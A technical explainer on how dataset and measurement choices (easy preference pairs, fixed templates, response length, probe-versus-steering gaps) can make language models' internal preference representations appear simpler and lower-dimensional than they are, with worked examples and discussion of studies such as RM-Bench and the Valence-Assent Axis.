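# How measurement choices make language-model preferences look simpler than they are

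## What a claim of simple preferences says, and how it is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more of it. When researchers repeatedly offer a model the same two tasks, or ask it to rate the same two draft answers, it tends to favor the same one. They call this regularity a preference, without taking a position on whether the model wants anything. Many studies look for the preference inside the network, among the thousands of numbers it computes while producing an answer. A good share of them report that the preference is surprisingly simple, in that a single pattern in those numbers, or a handful of patterns, accounts for what the model picks.

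Whether such a report is right depends on what "simple" means, and on how much of the simplicity came from the method of measurement.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation (or hidden state). In the transformer, the design nearly all current language models use, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Most studies of preferences use activations from this stream. In Gemma-3-27B, a downloadable Google model, each activation has 5,376 numbers.

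An activation is a list of 5,376 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with 5,376 axes. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, written as a list of the same length. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products to get a single number. For example, with only two entries, projecting the activation (4, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 4 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 3.2.

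The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store meaningful properties along directions like this, so that the projection measures how much of the property is present. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied it with linear probes, which are small models that predict a label from an activation. Probes that classified discs as black or white were 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% with the labels "mine" and "yours", so the representation looks non-linear only under the first pair of labels.

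### From choices to scores

The raw material for preferences is the preference pair: two responses, or two tasks, with a label on the preferred one. To get from pairs to numbers, most work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score $r$ and sets the chance that A beats B to the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, A wins about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the gap matters.

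The Bradley–Terry formula follows from simple assumptions about how a judge chooses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) supposes that the judge has a fixed utility for each response, adds a new random error to each utility in every comparison, and picks the response with the larger total. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), their difference follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Normally distributed errors give the similar Thurstonian model, which *Utility Engineering* (2025) fits to the choices of language models. The fitted numbers are the language model's utilities.

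A reward model does the same job for text it has never seen. Developers train it on preference pairs to score any response, then use the scores to train other models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a small linear head is added to a language model so that a single weight vector turns the final hidden state into the reward.

A utility is therefore one number per option by definition, and the fitting procedure returns one even when no single ordering matches the choices. For example, suppose three judges rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each judge is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues work through a cycle with these same odds. A win rate of 2/3 corresponds to a score gap of ln 2, about 0.69, so the three gaps around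 the cycle would have to add up to 2.08. But the gaps between any three numbers add up to zero around a loop. The best fit therefore gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

Dong and colleagues also show that a coarse representation can hide such a conflict. If the features given to the reward model do not distinguish two of the responses, the disagreement about them goes undetected, and a single score looks more adequate than it is. So when a study reports that a model's preferences "reduce to one scalar", the useful part is how well the scalar predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

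### Many attributes, one direction

A single score per option can combine many considerations. Suppose a judge scores responses on accuracy, brevity and politeness, with weights 3, 1 and 0.5. Response A has values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 on these attributes, and response B has 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. A scores 2.7 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 3.2, B scores 2.8, and A should win about 60% of the time. The three weights form one vector, (3, 1, 0.5), and its dot product with a response's attribute values gives the score. If a model stores each attribute along its own direction in activation space, adding the three directions with these weights gives one direction that represents the whole preference, and the same would hold for a thousand attributes.

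*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) represents each person's preferences as a weight vector over shared features. It shows that any fixed weighted sum of their utilities can also be represented by a single weight vector over the same features.

More directions are needed when judges weight the attributes differently. Suppose a second judge uses the weights 1, 3 and 0.5. A now scores 1.8 and B scores 3.6, so A wins only 14% of the time. No single vector reproduces both judges, but two vectors do, and they span a plane. If every further judge's weights are a blend of these two, the plane is enough for all of them. The number of directions needed is the rank of the table of weight vectors, meaning the number of independent directions in it. Neither the number of attributes nor the number of people determines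 that rank.

Several methods account for differences in preferences between people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn a shared set of features and then fit separate weights for each person. They were motivated by the case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, so a single pooled reward leaves nearly half of them dissatisfied. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) makes preferences depend on the person's context, using a low-rank matrix in place of a vector. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits the reward into several perpendicular vectors using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds the directions along which data vary most. According to the survey *Inverse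 Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), the first of these vectors lines up with the majority's preference, while others follow particular attributes. A researcher who kept only the first vector would find a one-dimensional preference because the minority's preferences had been discarded.

Weights can also change with the prompt (brevity matters more in a text message than in a contract) or with the persona a model has been told to adopt. But a model might already compute "brevity, where brevity is wanted" as a single feature. One fixed direction would then be enough, because the feature itself already accounts for the context. Linearity therefore always depends on the set of features, and a rich enough set can absorb a great deal of context. How far real models do this is an empirical question. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg,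 Beckmann and colleagues, 2026), a study of a "preference vector", found that shifts between personas took up at least two directions.

### One direction is not one concept

Naming a direction in a model's activations does not establish what it represents, because more than one name may fit. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) give an example in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judge 175 value statements, such as whether abortion should be legal, and took the direction along which its activations varied most. Projections onto that direction correlated at 0.964 with an independently derived axis for whether words are positive or negative, and at 0.995 with an axis for whether simple statements about alphabetical order are true. "Good" and "true" are different concepts, but here they share almost the same direction. Lu and colleagues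 interpret it as a common axis of valence and assent. For the tasks that end in a verdict, it seems hard to rule out a simpler interpretation, that the direction mostly tracks whether the model is about to answer favourably.

A direction can also capture features of the data other than the intended concept. If the polite responses in a dataset also happen to be the long ones, a direction that separates polite from rude will also separate long from short. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that even when a concept has its own direction, the one researchers recover from a finite set of contrasting examples may include other factors that occur alongside it.

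A single concept can also need more than one dimension. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point to the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The days of the week would ordinarily count as one concept, but representing them in a circle takes two dimensions.

### Four claims under one name

"Low-dimensional" can stand for at least four claims about preferences:

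- Prediction: projecting activations onto one direction gives a number that predicts choices.
- Removal: once that direction is gone, nothing left in the activations predicts them.
- Variance: most of the spread among activations lies along a few directions.
- Steering: adding a multiple of one direction while the model runs changes what it picks.

A small made-up example shows that prediction can hold while removal fails. Suppose the first coordinate of each activation is exactly an option's utility and the second is a slightly noisy copy. A probe will use the first coordinate and predict utility perfectly, so prediction holds. Removal fails because a new probe can still predict utility from the copy after the first coordinate is deleted.

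If the activations have a hundred unrelated coordinates that vary equally, and only one holds the utility, prediction and removal both hold for that coordinate, but it accounts for only 1% of the variance. If instead one coordinate records whether a text is in English or French and accounts for 90% of the variance, the activations are low-dimensional in the variance sense, but the dominant direction is unrelated to preference.

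Real data fall in between. In the study by Lu and colleagues, the leading direction had a correlation of 0.892 with the model's decisions and could be used to steer them, but it accounted for only 26.3% of the variance. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) described moral dilemmas using ten named directions in a text encoder's space, such as privacy and adherence to tradition. These directions covered about 15% of the variance, but they predicted people's choices 8.1 percentage points better than ten random directions.

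Prediction and steering can give different results because a network can represent information without using it. If no later layer takes input from a coordinate, a probe can find the utility there, but pushing on the coordinate will do nothing. Conversely, a coordinate that stays at zero on all ordinary inputs is useless to a probe, but pushing on it will change the choice if later layers add it to an option's score. Both kinds of gap occur in practice. Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma's choices almost completely with one direction, even though deleting that direction left 98–99% of the choices unchanged. They also found that a similar direction in a larger Qwen model predicted well but barely steered.

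The effect of steering also varies with the strength of the push. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports an S-shaped response, roughly linear for small pushes and then flattening out. The Bradley–Terry formula would give this curve if each unit of push added a fixed amount to the score gap. However, Braun (2026) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a vector that works on average often has no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs.

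The claims should also be kept separate because the best direction for reading a preference can differ from the right one to delete. Suppose the first coordinate is the utility plus a large disturbance, and the second is the disturbance alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the utility exactly, so the probe's direction is (1, −1), up to length. But the direction to delete is (1, 0), because deleting it leaves only the disturbance.

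Yao and colleagues give the general account. A steering vector is a displacement in activation space, while a probe is a rule for measuring positions in it, and the two change differently when the units change. If we stretch the first axis tenfold, a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The two vectors were identical before the stretch and are now about 79 degrees apart. Using a probe's weights as a steering vector therefore assumes that the model's own coordinates are the right ones for measuring angles. That assumption may well be sensible, but it is rarely stated.

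*Behavioral and Representational Evidence of Binomial Ordering Preferences in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies the preferred order in phrases like "salt and pepper", uses "low-dimensional" more loosely. It reports that preference strength sits in a "low-dimensional subspace" because a probe with about 12 nonzero weights out of 2,560 kept most of the accuracy of a fuller one. But a linear probe that outputs one number is a single direction however many of its weights are nonzero, and rotating the axes would change the number of nonzero weights without changing that direction.

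### The order of work in a typical study

Studies that claim a model's preferences are simple usually follow the steps below. The numbers come from *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026), which used probes trained on a few hundred labelled pairs to label many thousands more.

1. The researchers choose the options and pair them up. For Galatolo and Beloucif the dataset mattered more than anything else they varied: probes peaked above 75% accuracy on one collection of response pairs, Nectar, and levelled off around 60% on another, HH-RLHF, where human annotators agree with each other only about 63% of the time.

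2. They settle whose preferences to measure. The labels may come from people or from the model's own choices, with or without a persona prompt. Some studies stop at the labels, and others fit a utility to each option.

3. They run the model and record activations, at a layer and token position of their choosing. Galatolo and Beloucif found the middle-to-late layers best. Taking the last token or averaging over the response made little difference, but averaging over the prompt as well made preferred and rejected responses indistinguishable.

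4. They extract a direction. The usual options are the difference between the two groups' average activations, a trained probe, and the leading direction from PCA. Some train a sparse autoencoder instead, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

5. They count dimensions, which requires a stopping rule: a share of variance to reach, a cap on the rank of the probe, or a level of accuracy below which further directions no longer count.

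6. They intervene, by deleting the direction or by steering along it, and choose the layers, the tokens and the strength of the push.

7. They decide which new inputs to test on and which number to report. With Llama 2 on Nectar, Galatolo and Beloucif report a gap between the centres of the two groups of 3.73 standard deviations, computed over the whole activation space, and a probe accuracy of 78.3%. If two bell-shaped groups of equal size stood 3.73 standard deviations apart along a single line, a probe on that line would get about 97% right. The clusters in fact mostly overlap, and a reader who saw only the larger figure would not guess it.

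## Choosing the comparisons: easy pairs and repeated templates

A typical study starts by choosing options and pairing them. These choices can determine how simple the preferences will look, even before anyone records an activation. Two common practices cause most of the oversimplification. One is collecting pairs in which one response is better in every respect, and the other is generating all the pairs from a few fixed wordings.

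### When one response is better at everything

Suppose responses differ in precision and warmth. In 80% of a dataset's pairs, the preferred response is both more precise and warmer. In the other 20%, one response is more precise, the other is warmer, and which one people prefer depends on the prompt. Half of these prompts are tax questions, where people prefer the more precise response, and half are requests for a condolence note, where they prefer the warmer one.

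Each pair can be written as the preferred response minus the rejected one, with precision as the first coordinate. An easy pair is then (1, 1), while a mixed pair is (1, −1) for a tax question and (−1, 1) for a condolence note. If a researcher averages all the differences, the mixed pairs cancel and leave the direction (1, 1). Projecting onto that direction ranks nearly every easy pair correctly, say 97% with some noise. But it gives both responses in a mixed pair the same score, so it does no better than chance on those pairs. Tilting the direction towards precision does not help, because for every extra tax question it gets right, it gets another condolence note wrong.

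One direction therefore scores 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 50% = 87.6% overall. A richer readout, which lets the prompt change the weights, might get 97% of the easy pairs and 90% of the mixed ones right, which would raise the score to 95.6%.

The one-direction readout's accuracy of 87.6% looks high on its own, and it is 92% of the richer readout's accuracy. A researcher who stops adding directions at 90% of the best accuracy would therefore stop at one. The spread of the differences also makes one direction look sufficient, since 80% of their total squared length lies along (1, 1).

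The two readouts differ by 40 points on the mixed pairs, so their overall scores differ by 40 points times the share of mixed pairs in the data. If that share is 5%, the overall scores are 94.65% and 96.65%. With 500 test pairs, each score has a standard error of around one percentage point, so the difference is easy to miss. But 25 of those pairs are mixed, and on these alone the one-direction readout gets 12 or 13 right while the richer readout gets 22 or 23.

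None of this shows that a real model needs the second direction, since one of its features may already depend on the prompt. We cannot tell the two cases apart with the easy pairs.

### RM-Bench: splitting pairs by difficulty

Easy pairs are common because they take little effort to make. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-BENCH* that builders of earlier reward-model benchmarks often had a strong language model write the better response and a weak one write the worse. A reward model can then score well by recognizing which response came from the stronger model.

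Liu and colleagues' own benchmark has 1,327 prompts. For about four-fifths of them, the same model (GPT-4o) wrote both the correct and the wrong response, and the wrong one usually contains a specific error. For chat prompts, Liu and colleagues instructed the model to insert a factual mistake, which human annotators then checked. For code and math, they sampled many answers and kept one correct and one incorrect answer, judged by unit tests for code and by the known solution for math. The remaining fifth of the prompts are harmful requests, where the correct response is a refusal and an uncensored model wrote the harmful answer.

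In one example, a correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct response 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave a longer version of the wrong response 4.66.

To separate errors of substance from effects of style, Liu and colleagues produced a correct and a wrong response to each prompt in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

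| Correct response | Against short | Against detailed | Against detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

The more elaborate response is the correct one in the easy cells and the wrong one in the hard cells. A reward model that scored responses only on substance would have the same accuracy on easy, normal and hard cells, while one that scored them only on style would get 100% on easy, about 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

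The 2024 results were disappointingly close to the second pattern. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average, scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal pairs and 46.6% on hard pairs. Thirteen of the twenty best models scored below 50% on hard pairs. One model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, did better on hard pairs (69.4%) than on easy ones (57.5%), so it apparently favored the plainer response.

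More recent models do much better. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) lists scores of 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5% for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama base as the 2024 leader. Its developers credit a far larger and more carefully curated set of preference pairs. The old pattern persists, though. A 9-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues trained on an older public dataset scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%.

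Their experiments also show that an average can hide large changes in opposite directions. When they reweighted the training pairs, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0, but the overall score only went from 66.9% to 66.4%.

Some pairs in the hard group are still easy. In one training run of the same 9-billion-parameter model, accuracy on hard pairs was 17.8% for math but 96.7% for harmful prompts that call for a refusal. The difference between refusing and complying is so large that formatting hardly matters.

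RM-Bench is good for splitting pairs by difficulty, but it does not test for a second preference direction. The correct response wins for every prompt, so a single direction that tracks correctness and ignores style could score perfectly. The recent Skywork model, which gives each response a single number, gets 93.5% on hard pairs. A low score on hard pairs indicates a single direction that relies on style, a bias that other work studies separately. Testing for prompt-dependent preferences would require a version of the same grid in which some prompts reverse the winner, for example by asking for the shortest usable answer.

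### When every example has the same format

Repeated wording causes a different problem. If both responses in a pair share a format, its contribution largely cancels in the difference between them, but if their formats differ in the same way in every pair, this adds the same vector to every difference.

Suppose each difference is the sum of a content part, which has length 1 and a new direction each time, and a format part, which has length 2 and never changes. If all these parts are perpendicular, any two differences have a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8 (the cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones), and a single direction accounts for at least 80% of the total squared length. Averaging a hundred differences shrinks the content part to about 0.1 and leaves the format part at 2, so the researcher gets a clean, stable direction that is almost entirely format.

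Top reward models now score close to the maximum on *RewardBench*, a widely used benchmark. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that in the benchmark's math pairs, the preferred solution often puts its final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A probe could separate many of these pairs from this formatting difference, without any information about the math.

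The shared part can also come from the baseline. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group", "ring" and "tree". Each vector was a model's average activation over several dozen texts about the concept, minus a baseline. When the baseline was a fixed collection of general mathematical writing, vectors for different concepts had average cosines of 0.68 to 0.79 in the four models tested.

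That made unrelated concepts look alike. Texts about a concept score 1 on that concept. In one 7-billion-parameter model, they scored 0.96 on its direct parent ("integral domain" is the parent of "field") and 0.86 on an unrelated concept. Gangloff then subtracted the average over all the concepts instead. This guaranteed that the cosines would fall to zero, but not that the scores would drop as they did, to 0.76 for the parent and −0.03 for the unrelated concept.

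The shared part was a style of writing. When Gangloff steered strongly with the uncorrected vectors, 94% of the words the model produced were connectives such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". Steering with random directions did not have this effect. Someone who had compared only the uncorrected vectors might have reported that mathematical concepts lie close to a single direction, when that direction mostly represents the style in which proofs are written.

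Gangloff also found that the standard vectors, even after the correction, could not show whether a particular object belongs to a particular structure, such as whether the integers form an abelian group. In a 32-billion-parameter model, their AUC (the chance that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member) was 0.44–0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Gangloff then built new vectors from yes-or-no questions about membership, using the activations at the object's name, and these scored 0.82–0.89 on the same questions. On ordinary texts, however, the new vectors still got at most two of six closely matched comparisons right. Both kinds of vector are differences between average activations from the same model, so the higher AUC came from the choice of texts, token position and reference.

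The choice of negative examples also affects what a direction measures. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) extracted directions for 17 concepts from pairs of sentences, where the second sentence was supposed to lack the concept. Human raters found that for three concepts, the second sentence often expressed the opposite. The "moral valence" pairs were the worst. Their negatives were morally bad rather than neutral, and none of the ten pairs checked was clearly valid. Henry notes that a probe can still separate opposites, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Pairing an excellent response with a terrible one creates the same ambiguity. The resulting direction may track quality or badness, and only pairs with a middling response can show which.

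### How negated sentences added a dimension to truth

Research on true and false statements is the clearest case of a second dimension that appeared only when researchers changed the examples. Several groups had trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones, and some described a "truth direction". Others then found that a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Bhopal is in India" failed on sentences containing "not".

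Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They used six sets of factual statements, on topics such as cities, chemical symbols and animal classes. Five of the six used one fixed template each. They then made a negated copy of every set and modelled each activation as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $t_P$ is a second direction whose meaning reverses for negated statements.

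With only affirmative statements, p is always +1. The two vectors then appear only as the sum $t_G + t_P$, and no amount of such data can separate them. A researcher finds one direction, and it works well on new topics too. For negated statements, truth instead moves the activation along $t_G - t_P$. If the two vectors are perpendicular, projecting this onto the first direction gives a number proportional to

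$$(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If the lengths are equal, the result is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the result is negative and the probe classifies true statements as false.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors on all but one topic and tested them on the one left out. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while the second direction did well on affirmative statements but got almost every negated one wrong. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Llama and Gemma models. Two dimensions were enough for all the kinds of sentence they tried, including those joined by "and" or "or".

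Later work has found both failures that the formula allows, and they depend on the layer and the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple affirmative facts, and from layer 4 onward they were nearly perfect on such facts. On negated facts, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUC of about 0, meaning they ranked almost every true statement below the false ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both affirmative and negated facts.

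*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar reversal in two base models, which were not trained to follow instructions. Probes could read the truth of every negated statement from the activations. But a probe trained on simple statements separated the negated ones the wrong way round, by 1.28 standard deviations in one model and 1.43 in the other. This probe probably tracked whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". After the models were fine-tuned on example conversations, the same kind of probe separated the negated statements the right way round. This fits the suggestion in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that this sort of generalization depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

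### The Valence-Assent Axis

Lu and colleagues found a direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when it judged 175 value statements, and named it the Valence-Assent Axis. It is the most direct evidence for a single axis of judgment, and it comes from a small number of prompt templates, so it is a good test of the points above.

They asked for each judgment in two formats. In one, the model answered A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it gave a rating from 0 to 9. They recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. They then computed the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, from 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half and opposed about half. At layer 28, this component had the 0.892 correlation with the model's decision. No other component's correlation with the decision exceeded 0.3.

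Balancing the verdicts is sensible, but it affects the result. The instructions were identical for every item and the topics varied widely, so the verdict the model was about to give was the one thing that split the whole set in half. The first principal component of such data will tend to track the verdict. It is therefore less surprising that one component does so than that the same component matters in other tasks.

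The evidence for that comes mostly from steering. Lu and colleagues added multiples of the axis to the activations while the model classified news headlines as positive or negative. Its answers shifted in the steered direction, with regression coefficients of 0.734 for a two-way choice and 0.839 for ratings, where zero would mean no effect. This effect on headlines was not guaranteed by the choice of steering strengths, whereas the steady effect on value statements partly was, because Lu and colleagues had picked a range across which responses to those statements rose steadily.

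Steering also affected reasoning. Pushing the model towards the wrong answer on questions of alphabetical order or general fact made it get more of them wrong, and it often produced a false argument that fitted the wrong answer.

All of these results held in eight models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. For headlines, the coefficients ranged from 0.537 to 0.776 for two-way choices and from 0.670 to 0.913 for ratings. The best layers were between 42% and 74% of the way through the network.

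### Does the axis only encode the coming "yes"?

The results so far could also mean, as the simpler interpretation raised earlier suggests, that the axis encodes only that the model is about to answer "yes", much as a reward model has a direction for its own output. The researchers read the activation right before the model gave its verdict, which fits this interpretation.

Some of the data support the skeptic. In one task, models judged statements such as "'a' comes before 'b' in alphabetical order". The smallest Qwen model got 69% right, and position along the axis predicted its own answers with an AUC of 0.999 but the correct answers with an AUC of only 0.719. Gemma-2-9B got 51% right, with AUCs of 1.000 and 0.706. If the axis measured truth, it should not match a model's answers so closely when they are wrong. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model is an exception, with AUCs of 0.938 for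 its own answers and 0.999 for the correct ones.

One of the steered transcripts also supports this. Lu and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B towards agreement and asked whether "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically. The model correctly reasoned that "house" comes first, but still answered "right".

Two parts of the study address this objection. The first is a test in which the model saw a row of X's followed by two words and chose one of the words. Steering strongly affected its choices in 80 pairs with one good and one bad word, such as "durable" and "short-lived" (coefficient 0.795). It had no clear effect in 20 neutral pairs, such as "banana" and "apple" (0.03, with a confidence interval that includes zero).

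The neutral pairs are weaker evidence than the valenced pairs, because neither "banana" nor "apple" is a "yes", so the skeptic would also predict no effect. The valenced pairs are better because some of them, such as "durable" and "short-lived", can't be read as verdicts, although others, such as "correct" and "incorrect", can. In the two-way prompts for value statements, headlines and alphabetical order, the favorable answer was always listed first, so the axis might have encoded "pick the first option". This test also rules out that explanation, because the researchers balanced the order of the words and still found the effect.

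The second reply comes from an open-ended task in which the model critically evaluated 30 debatable statements and ended each answer with a one-sentence conclusion. Steering moved both the conclusion (coefficient 0.785) and the reasoning before it (0.467). If the axis only affected the final "yes" or "no" token, the reasoning would not have changed.

The replies refute the skeptic's narrow claim that the axis stands for one particular answer token, but not the broader claim that it stands for an inclination to agree. In the open-ended task, the model was still agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, so a push towards agreement could shape its argument from the first word. Lu and colleagues partly accept the broader claim. They describe the axis as a control signal for assent and say that it mainly reflects the model's confidence rather than external correctness. The word-pair result suggests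 that the axis also includes some valence.

### Correlated projections can come from different axes

The researchers got the correlations of 0.964 for valence and 0.995 for truth by projecting a set of activations onto each of two axes and correlating the two lists of projections. Such a correlation can be close to 1 even when the axes point in quite different directions.

Suppose the activations form two clusters, one for "yes" and one for "no", with random noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The cluster centers lie at +10 and −10 on a line. Two axes each have a cosine of 0.5 with that line and a cosine of 0.25 with each other, so they are about 76 degrees apart. On either axis, the centers fall at +5 and −5, and the variance is 25 from the centers plus 1 from the noise. The covariance between the two projections is 25 from the centers plus 0.25 from the noise that the axes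 share. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{25 + 0.25}{25 + 1} \approx 0.97$$

Almost all of the correlation comes from the distance between the clusters. It would be 0.625 if the centers were at +2 and −2. Within either cluster alone, it is 0.25, which is the actual cosine between the axes.

Statements that a model either accepts or rejects are likely to form clusters like these. But Lu and colleagues also report in their supplement an entry-by-entry correlation of the axes themselves, which comes close to measuring the cosine between them.

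| Model | Valence: projections | Valence: axes | Truth: projections | Truth: axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
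| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |

The study's other correlations also differ in what they compare. The 0.892 correlation is between a projection and the model's decision, so it doesn't measure the angle between two axes. The study reports 0.988 for an axis from simple arithmetic statements without describing what was compared, but a value that high suggests projections. The 0.761 correlation between the A/B format and the 0–9 format compares axes.

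When the same model judged the same kind of statement in two answer formats, the cosine between its axes was only 0.761. Some of the shortfall is probably estimation error, because the researchers fitted each axis in thousands of dimensions from little more than a hundred examples. Compared with 0.761, the cosines of 0.640 for truth and 0.556 for valence are substantial. They are also far above chance, since Gangloff puts the typical cosine between unrelated directions at about 0.015 in two models of broadly similar size.

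The axes for value, valence and truth clearly have something in common, and the steering results suggest that the common part affects behavior. The study's phrase "near-perfect alignment" fits the projections but not the axes. If we read the correlations as cosines, the value and truth axes in the 14-billion-parameter model are about 50 degrees apart, a large enough angle that a second dimension could distinguish good from true.

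### Stratifying by margin and holding out templates

A researcher can check whether easy pairs dominate the accuracy score by sorting the test pairs by margin, meaning how strongly one option beats the other, and reporting accuracy for each band of margins, both for one direction and for a richer readout. The margin can be the gap between fitted utilities or the share of repeated choices that went the same way. It should not come from the probe under test, because the pairs it scores most confidently would then look like the easy ones.

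The evidence for a second direction is a difference in accuracy between the one-direction readout and the richer readout within a band. Low accuracy at small margins is not enough by itself. If one option wins 60% of the time (a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.4), no readout can be expected to match more than 60% of the individual choices, so both readouts will score close to 60%. In the mixed pairs from the first example, the one-direction readout scored 50% and the richer readout scored 90%.

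Sorting by margin can also miss mixed pairs. People may feel strongly that a condolence note should be warm, so a pair can have a wide margin even though precision and warmth favor different responses. It therefore helps to also split pairs by whether the known attributes favor the same response, and to write extra pairs where they don't. A few hundred of these mixed pairs are likely to reveal more about dimensionality than many thousands of easy ones.

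To check whether a direction depends on the template, a researcher can fit it on all but one wording or answer format and test it on the one left out. The held-out data must differ in a way that could expose the dependence. A truth probe trained on affirmative sentences passes a test on new topics but fails on negated sentences, so holding out only topics would have made a single truth direction look well supported. Varying the answer key, option order and question polarity covers the most obvious risks. If the data form two clusters, the researcher should also compare axes directly or correlate projections within each cluster.

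Rewording the question would separate the two main interpretations of the Valence-Assent Axis. Lu and colleagues asked whether a headline was positive or negative. If the question were "Is this headline negative?", the correct answer for a cheerful headline would be "no". That headline should still fall on the positive side if the axis tracks valence, but on the negative side if it tracks assent.

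## Response length and other surface features in preference data

Researchers rarely control the length of the preferred responses, even though they choose their own templates. In most preference datasets, the preferred response tends to be longer and often has more lists and headings. These features vary from pair to pair, so rewording the question does not remove them, and any method for finding what separates preferred from rejected responses will pick them up.

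### How length enters a preference direction

Suppose a model stores quality along a direction $u$ and length along a perpendicular direction $v$. For each pair, take the preferred response's activation minus the rejected one's:

$$\Delta h = a\,\Delta q\,u + b\,\Delta \ell\,v$$

Here Δq and Δℓ are the differences in quality and length, each in units of its own standard deviation, and $a$ and $b$ are how far one such unit moves the activation. Averaging over all pairs gives the mean-difference direction:

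$$d = a\,\overline{\Delta q}\,u + b\,\overline{\Delta \ell}\,v$$

Each part is how much the feature differs between preferred and rejected responses, multiplied by how strongly the model stores that feature. Only the first factor relates to what people prefer.

For example, if preferred responses are on average 0.5 units better and 0.3 units longer, and the model stores length four times as strongly as quality ($a = 1$, $b = 4$), then $d = 0.5u + 1.2v$. Response length accounts for 85% of the squared norm of $d$ (1.44 of 1.69), even though quality differs more between the two groups. The cosine between $d$ and the length direction is 0.92.

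If the differences are independent and bell-shaped, the preferred response is longer in 62% of pairs, and we can work out how often each readout ranks a pair correctly:

| Readout | All pairs | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 64% | 99% | 7% |
| Best linear probe | 72% | 84% | 53% |
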